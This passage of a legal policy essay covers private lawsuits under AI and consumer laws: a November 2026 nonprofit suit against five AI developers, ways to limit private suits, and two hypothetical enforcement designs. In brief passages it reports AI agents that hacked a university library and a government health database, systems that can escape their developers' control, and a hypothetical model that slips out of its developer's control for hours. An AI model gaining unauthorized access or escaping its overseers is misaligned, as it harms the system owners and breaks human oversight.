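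If plaintiffs are right, a subscriber who overpaid because of a developer's false safety promise could ask a judge to order the developer to run the test it skipped. Someone who never paid the developer would usually have no claim, even if skipping the test put her in equal danger.

### The November 2026 suit against five developers

Four nonprofits are testing how broadly the unfair competition law applies. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. EconoTimes reports that they want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of filing. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

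The complaint calls five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The two development practices are building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. None of the five is simply a failure to publish or follow a framework under SB 53. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance.

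The nonprofits can sue only if at least one of them has lost money or property. The Irreplaceable Education Fund says it moved resources from other work to deal with AI risks. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' group had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The spending had to serve the group's existing mission and could not be a cost of the lawsuit. A federal court would probably be stricter. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court held that an organization cannot "spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against a defendant's actions.

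The plaintiffs must also base their claims on violations of other laws. Of the five practices, this is easiest for hacking, because breaking into a computer is already illegal. The complaint describes AI agents that tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health database. But hacking laws usually require a person to act knowingly, and the developers may say that no employee knew what the agents were doing. No law plainly forbids building a more capable model. Public nuisance law is broad enough to cover some dangerous activities, but a private person can normally sue only if she suffers a different kind of harm from the general public.

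The plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own warnings as evidence of danger. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Such warnings help show that the companies knew of the risk, but not that any particular practice breaks the law. The plaintiffs' use of them also gives some support to the opponents' prediction about candor, since a lawyer who read this complaint might advise executives to stop making such estimates in public.

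The relief is probably the greatest obstacle. California judges can decline to decide an unfair competition claim if doing so would require them to regulate a complex industry, and few would want to decide how capable every new model from five companies may be. A narrower order would be easier to defend. Florida's attorney general has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and Bot Mutiny reports that the request was still pending in mid-November.

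The suit differs from a typical nuisance suit because the nonprofits seek an injunction, not damages, so the companies cannot end it simply by paying a class. As of November 13, no judge had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. The companies can ask the judge to dismiss the case before discovery, and the ruling on that request could decide whether a nonprofit's spending on AI risk is enough for it to sue a developer in a California court.

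## Ways to limit private suits and how they have worked

A legislature can allow private suits on different terms than Illinois did in 2008. In January 2024, while Vermont was considering a privacy bill, the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic advised Representative Stephanie Jerome in *Private Rights of Action for Data Privacy* (2024) that a private right of action "is not an all-or-nothing proposition." If a broad right was impractical, the clinic suggested allowing suits only over sensitive data, such as biometrics and children's information, and over the sale of personal data. Damages would rise with the severity of the harm and the company's bad intent.

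Keir Lamont of the Future of Privacy Forum took a similar view of a federal privacy bill on the Regulatory Transparency Project's panel *Private Rights of Action in Data Policy Settlements* (2022). The bill would have delayed private suits for two years, kept them in federal court and denied statutory damages for procedural violations. Many plaintiffs would also have had to notify regulators and give the company a chance to fix the problem. A House committee approved the bill 53 to 2, but it never became law.

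Two law professors would give government agencies more control over private suits. In *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (2005), Stephenson argues that the value of private suits varies by statute, so legislatures should often let the agency that administers a law decide who may sue under it. An agency can see how the suits affect its own work and can change the rules faster than a legislature. In *Agencies as Litigation Gatekeepers* (2013), Engstrom calls the usual limits, such as lower damages or stricter filing rules, "blunt calibration devices" because they discourage good and bad claims alike. He sees more promise in having agencies review private suits.

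Stephenson also wanted courts to defer to federal agencies when a statute was unclear about private suits. That part of his plan relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court has since overturned, as *The Beleaguered Sovereign* (2025) notes. A state legislature could still expressly authorize its attorney general to decide whether private suits are allowed.

### Requiring an injury

An injury requirement, like the one in Oregon's chatbot law, blocks most suits by people who were not injured, but it blocks few nuisance suits because a plaintiff with a weak case can still allege an injury. It also weakens deterrence of violations that have not yet hurt anyone, unless the state enforces the law itself.

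California tried a milder version in its Private Attorneys General Act of 2004 (PAGA), which lets employees sue their employers on the state's behalf for civil penalties over labor violations, such as unpaid overtime and missed breaks. A worker who had suffered one violation could once sue over others that affected only her coworkers. For claims begun since June 19, 2024, she can generally sue only over violations she suffered herself within the past year. She does not have to show any harm beyond the violation.

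Filings did not fall much, if at all. A worker must notify California and her employer before suing, and the state received 8,846 notices in the year beginning July 2024, according to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons in Support of Proposed Regulatory Action* (2026). The *Private Attorneys General Act Review* (2025) counts 7,780 for 2023. A lawyer can usually satisfy the new rule by finding a client who suffered the common violations. But each notice may cover less than before. Four law firms that advise employers reported narrower lawsuits and faster settlements, according to the California Restaurant Association's *PAGA Reform 2024* (2025).

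### Limiting the damages

A per-person rule keeps a person's claim from growing each time a company repeats the same violation. Illinois adopted one for its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2024, and BIPA filings fell by 65 percent the next year, though the rule was not the only reason. The rule does little to limit the total a company could owe when the class is very large, as Apple's $32.5 billion in potential liability shows.

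One way to limit private suits is to cap the total damages a class can recover. The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act limits a class's statutory damages to $500,000 or 1 percent of the company's net worth, whichever is less. If a debt collector worth $200 million breaks the law against 500 people, each can receive up to $1,000. If it does the same to a million people, each can receive up to 50 cents. A fixed cap therefore deters least when a violation affects the most people. A cap of 1 percent of annual revenue, with no dollar maximum, would avoid part of this problem. For a chatbot company with $10 billion in revenue, that cap would be $100 million.

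Under California's data-breach law, if a company's unreasonable security lets someone steal certain personal data, each affected consumer can recover between $100 and $750 per incident, or actual damages if those are greater. A breach affecting one million Californians could therefore cost between $100 million and $750 million, but settlements can be far smaller. In one of the first cases under the law, the children's clothing company Hanna Andersson and its software supplier Salesforce settled for $400,000 with a nationwide class of about 200,000 people, or about $2 per person. Only the Californians in that class could have claimed the statutory amount.

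Damages limits have almost no effect on nuisance suits, because they do not make a defense any cheaper.

### Time to fix the violation

Before seeking statutory damages under the data-breach law, a Californian must tell the company which provisions it violated and wait 30 days. If the company cures the violation and promises in writing not to repeat it, she can recover only her actual losses. But improving security after a breach does not legally count as a cure. Companies can rarely get stolen data back, so the cure period offers them little protection in the cases where damages are largest.

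A cure period would work better for a missing AI notice, which a company can add in an afternoon. The cure period would stop many no-injury suits and some nuisance suits, because fixing a minor problem often costs less than settling. But it would also give companies less reason to comply before the first complaint.

The 2024 PAGA reform reduces that problem by requiring employers to compensate workers as part of the cure. An employer with fewer than 100 employees has 33 days after a notice to propose a cure. If the state holds a conference, the whole process can take 142 days. Such a delay is acceptable for unpaid overtime, which an employer can repay with interest, but not for a chatbot that mishandles suicidal users. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic recommends cure periods only where a company can effectively cure the harm.

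### Telling the state first

Proposition 65, which California voters adopted in 1986, requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals linked to cancer or reproductive harm. Anyone can sue in the public interest without having been hurt, and the penalty is up to $2,500 per violation per day.

The plaintiff must first notify the company, the attorney general and local prosecutors, then wait at least 60 days. She must also file a certificate of merit, which states that she has consulted an expert and has a good case. If a public prosecutor pursues the violation, she cannot sue. These rules should prevent duplicate cases and discourage baseless ones without weakening deterrence much, apart from the delay.

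It has not kept the number of claims low. About 40 private enforcers sent 5,398 notices in 2024, according to the National Law Review. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026) reports over 2,600 more in the part of 2026 it covers. CalChamber's *Proposition 65* (2025) reports that settlements rose from more than 890, worth over $26 million, in 2022 to more than 1,300, worth over $101 million, in 2024. CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, opposes what it calls "shakedown" lawsuits but takes its figures from the attorney general. The figures are hard for outsiders to check because the newest yearly summary in the California Attorney General's *Annual Settlement Reports* covers 2019.

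The average settlement was about $29,000 in 2022 and $78,000 in 2024. Both averages are well below the cost of a full defense, which is consistent with nuisance suits but could also reflect small, genuine violations. Attorney General Rob Bonta credits enforcement of the law with getting companies to reduce lead and other toxic chemicals in infant formula, children's jewelry and ceramic tableware, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026). Public prosecutors brought some of those cases, so private suits account for only part of that effect. Still, this is some of the better evidence that a law open to nuisance suits can also make products safer.

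The attorney general can object to a private settlement, but a judge decides whether to approve it. The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026) gives four examples of objections, and judges approved three of the settlements anyway. In one example, Attorney General Bonta argued that the canned-fish company Bumble Bee could let mercury exposure increase without warning anyone. A reform that Bonta sponsored became law on September 27, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 2577* (2026). The bill's June version required judges to find that a settlement benefits the public, and let them approve its other terms while reconsidering the lawyers' fees.

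Under PAGA, the agency receives more notices than its officials can read. It has 65 days to say whether it will investigate, but many notices repeat the same generic allegations, which makes it hard to tell serious cases from trivial ones. Five law firms sent 24 percent of the notices in 2024–25, and one lawyer sent 597. One firm sent 409 notices and reported only 63 lawsuits, while another sent 222 and reported five. The agency suspects such firms of using notices to get quick settlements and fees, though it acknowledges that some may have sued without reporting it.

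Even light screening seems to help. The agency ordered lawyers to correct deficient notices in 178 cases, and the lawyers abandoned about a quarter of those cases. But the cases equal only 2 percent of a year's notices. In February 2026 the agency proposed a standard form and stricter rules on what facts a notice must contain.

An important part of the design is whether a private suit can proceed when officials do nothing. Under what Engstrom calls a veto, the suit goes ahead unless the agency stops it. Under a license, it goes ahead only if the agency approves. An overworked agency would therefore let nearly every suit through under a veto and almost none under a license. Engstrom knew of no existing system that used a license. A license would stop more nuisance suits, but it would also block private suits when an attorney general is unwilling to act, and those cases are one of the main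 reasons to allow private suits.

### Paying informers

If a company hides a violation, outsiders may never learn enough to sue. The federal False Claims Act deals with this by rewarding people who expose fraud against the government, such as a hospital that bills for treatment it never gave. An informer files a complaint on the government's behalf and gives her evidence to the Justice Department, which has 60 days to decide whether to take over the case and often gets more time. If it takes over, she receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery. If it declines, she can continue alone and receive 25 to 30 percent.

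In fiscal year 2024, informers filed 979 suits under the federal False Claims Act, and the government recovered more than $2.4 billion from cases that informers had started. The law has two main protections against abuse. The Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss a weak case, and an informer usually cannot sue over facts that are already public. Because of the second rule, lawyers usually cannot build a business on checking companies' websites for missing documents, as they could under Proposition 65.

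Informer suits strengthen deterrence because any employee might report a violation. But an informer may delay reporting, since the reward grows with the fraud. Engstrom (2013), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, found that the department's screening decisions reflected its own resources and the defendant's corporate power, not just the merits.

### Suits that pay the plaintiff nothing

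Plaintiffs in Clean Water Act citizen suits can win a court order and their lawyers' fees, but no damages. This keeps people with no losses from collecting large sums, but a lawyer can still profit from a weak case if the company pays the lawyer's fees to end it. Some settlements also require the company to fund unrelated environmental projects. Stephenson reports that critics consider this funding a hidden transfer of money to environmental groups.

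The act also requires 60 days' notice before a private suit, and it bars the suit if the government is diligently pursuing its own. In 1992, Friends of the Earth gave notice that it would sue Laidlaw, a company whose South Carolina plant was discharging too much mercury. Laidlaw asked the state to sue it first. The company's lawyer drafted the state's complaint, Laidlaw paid the filing fee, and the two sides settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. A federal judge ruled that the state had not been diligent and let the citizen suit continue. He eventually imposed a penalty of $405,800, although he had found that Laidlaw gained about $1.1 million by breaking the law.

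By the time of that judgment, Laidlaw had been complying with its mercury limit for years, so the suit may have achieved its main purpose. But a citizen generally cannot sue over a violation that has completely stopped. A company can therefore break the law until it receives a notice and then comply, as it can with a cure period.

### Exempting smaller companies

A few months after the Harvard memo, Vermont's legislature passed H.121, a privacy bill with a narrow private right of action. People could have sued only data brokers and companies that handled the data of at least 100,000 Vermont consumers, and only over certain violations involving sensitive data. The right would have expired after two years. Governor Phil Scott vetoed the bill in June 2024. He acknowledged that the right was narrow, but thought it would still hurt mid-sized employers and make Vermont an outlier. The Senate failed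 to override the veto, so these limits were never tested.

Such an exemption protects the startups that CCIA worries about, but leaves people harmed by small companies without a claim. If a legislature uses this limit for chatbots, it should probably measure company size by users rather than employees, since a company with 30 employees can have millions of users. The limit would change little in frontier-model laws, because their main duties already apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

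### Protecting companies that pass an audit

A state could also protect a developer from some suits if an independent auditor finds that the developer followed the law. Similarly, Ohio has since 2018 given companies a defense to some data breach claims if their security programs follow a recognized framework.

The PAGA reform lets employers reduce their penalties by taking steps to comply, as Mondaq's *A New Day in the Life of a PAGA Action* explains. An employer that took all reasonable steps before it received a notice, which can include auditing its payroll and training its supervisors, generally pays at most 15 percent of the penalty. If it takes those steps within 60 days after the notice, the limit is 30 percent. The four law firms that represent employers report that businesses now conduct more audits and training. The firms have an interest in praising the reform, but the incentive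 to comply is strong. On a $2 million penalty, acting before a notice generally saves an employer at least $1.7 million.

AI audits are a riskier basis for protection from suits. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, and an audit covering the past year may miss a test skipped last week. Officials may not catch a poor audit, as New York City's experience with hiring software suggests. A cautious legislature could let a good audit reduce penalties and fixed sums but never compensation for an injury. It could also deny this reduction to any developer that withheld information from its auditor.

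### Which limits address which complaints

| Limit | Nuisance suits | No-injury suits | Excessive damages | Violations that may go unpunished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury requirement | Little effect | Blocks most | Reduces them by shrinking the class | Those that have not hurt anyone yet |
| One recovery per person | Little effect | Makes them less profitable | Reduces them, except in huge classes | Repeated violations against one person |
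| Cap per class | Little effect | Makes them less profitable | Prevents them | Those that affect millions of people |
| Cure period | Stops some | Stops those over fixable breaches | Prevents them if the company cures | First violations |
| Notice to the state | Stops some if officials screen notices | Little effect | Little effect | Few |
| Informer rewards | Officials can seek dismissal | Allows them on purpose | Depends on the penalty | Those that no insider reports |
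| Injunction and fees only | Stops some, but fees remain | Allows them on purpose | Prevents them | Those that have already stopped |
| Large companies only | Protects small companies | Protects small companies | Protects small companies | Those by small companies |
| Audit protection | Little effect unless it bars the suit | Makes them less profitable | Reduces them | Those that the auditor misses |

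Nuisance suits are the hardest to stop with these limits, because they depend on how much it costs a company to get rid of a weak claim. Andrew Kingman, who represents an industry coalition on privacy, told the Regulatory Transparency Project panel that making the loser pay would deter questionable suits, though it would deter some good ones too. Requiring evidence at the start is less harsh, provided the plaintiff can get it before suing.

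### A chatbot that gives no crisis referral

Suppose a law requires a company's chatbot to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, and for three months the chatbot fails to do so. It talks with 10,000 such users during that time. Fifty of them can show that the failure contributed to an injury, with losses averaging $60,000.

A limited statute could let those 50 users sue, or their families if they have died. Each would recover actual damages or $5,000, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. The minimum would apply once per person, however many messages the chatbot mishandled. The company would owe about $3 million plus fees. If the statute instead required the company to pay $1,000 to each of the 10,000 users, it would owe $10 million, almost all of it to people who could show no injury.

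An injured user could sue immediately, because no cure could undo her injury, but she would send the attorney general a copy of her complaint. An uninjured user could seek only an injunction, and only after giving the company 30 days to start making referrals. The attorney general could seek penalties for the other 9,950 users.

To discourage nuisance suits, the law could require the plaintiff to file the relevant transcript under seal. A judge could then dismiss a case early if the user never expressed suicidal thoughts or the chatbot referred her to help. Causation would still be hard to prove. If the company had no crisis protocol, the legislature could require the company to prove that a referral would have made no difference. This would make good claims easier to win, but also some doubtful ones.

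### A developer that hides an incident

In the second case, a developer loses control of a model for several hours, regains it, and decides not to tell the state. No outsider notices. An injury requirement would rule out nearly every plaintiff, and a class action would have no sensible class.

An informer suit fits this case better. An employee or contractor with direct knowledge would file a sealed complaint on the state's behalf and give her evidence to the attorney general. The seal would keep attackers from learning the model's weaknesses. The attorney general would have 60 days to take over the suit, ask a judge to dismiss it for stated reasons, or let her continue. If the developer fired her, her lawsuit over retaliation would be separate.

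The reward would need to be larger than current penalties allow. An informer who received a quarter of SB 315's $1 million maximum for a first violation would get $250,000, which may not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk her career. If the law charged $50,000 for each day of concealment, a developer that hid an incident for 200 days would owe $10 million, and the informer would receive $2.5 million. To keep the informer from waiting while the penalty grew, the law could reduce her share if she delayed more than 60 days after learning of the incident.

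| | Missing crisis referral | Hidden incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who sues | An injured user or her family | An employee or contractor, for the state |
| For what | Harm that the missing referral helped cause | The penalty for not reporting |
| Notice | Copy to the attorney general; 30 days only for an uninjured user seeking an injunction | Sealed complaint; 60 days for the attorney general to decide |
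| Amount | Actual damages or $5,000, plus fees | $50,000 per day, of which the informer gets about a quarter |

Anyone hurt by the hidden incident, or by a later one that a report would have prevented, could still sue the developer for negligence. New York and Illinois would have to amend their frontier-model laws to allow the informer suit.

### Do limits empty the right, or do lawyers get around them?

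Supporters of private suits worry that limits that seem moderate individually will together block most good claims. If a statute has four limits and each independently stops 30 percent of good claims, only 24 percent survive. In the earlier deterrence example, the chance that a violator pays would fall from 20 percent to about 5 percent, and the sanction needed to match $50,000 of harm would rise from $250,000 to about $1 million. Legislatures that add limits, however, usually lower the sanction.

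Some evidence supports this worry. Engstrom cites Stephen Choi's research on a 1995 federal law that made securities suits harder to bring. Choi found that the law would have kept out a substantial number of suits that were not nuisance suits, because they lacked obvious signs of fraud at the start. A rule that demands evidence early could likewise keep out a family whose only evidence is in a chatbot company's files, so it should also require the company to hand over the chat transcript.

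Opponents think lawyers will adapt to any limit. Kingman argues that they can use a vague or complex statute to obtain a settlement by threatening a company with millions of dollars in costs for searching its electronic records. The number of PAGA notices, still in the thousands after the reform, supports his argument. Lawyers could respond to an injury requirement by recruiting subscribers who say they overpaid, and to a class cap by filing thousands of individual claims. In the two designs above, the provisions most likely to be abused are the $5,000 minimum, which might attract exaggerated claims of distress, and the informer's reward, which might attract employees with a grudge.

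Both objections are partly right, and the balance may shift as lawyers learn a new law, so it matters how easily the state can adjust the limits. Amending Proposition 65 takes a two-thirds vote in each house, and any amendment must further the law's purposes. Several bills to tighten its certificate of merit have failed. An AI law could let the attorney general change the notice rules or suspend a category of suits that had produced mostly nuisance claims, as Stephenson suggests for federal agencies. Engstrom warns that this could put "the fox to the henhouse" if companies gained influence over the official in charge. A legislature could guard against that by making each suspension expire after a year or two unless legislators voted to extend it.
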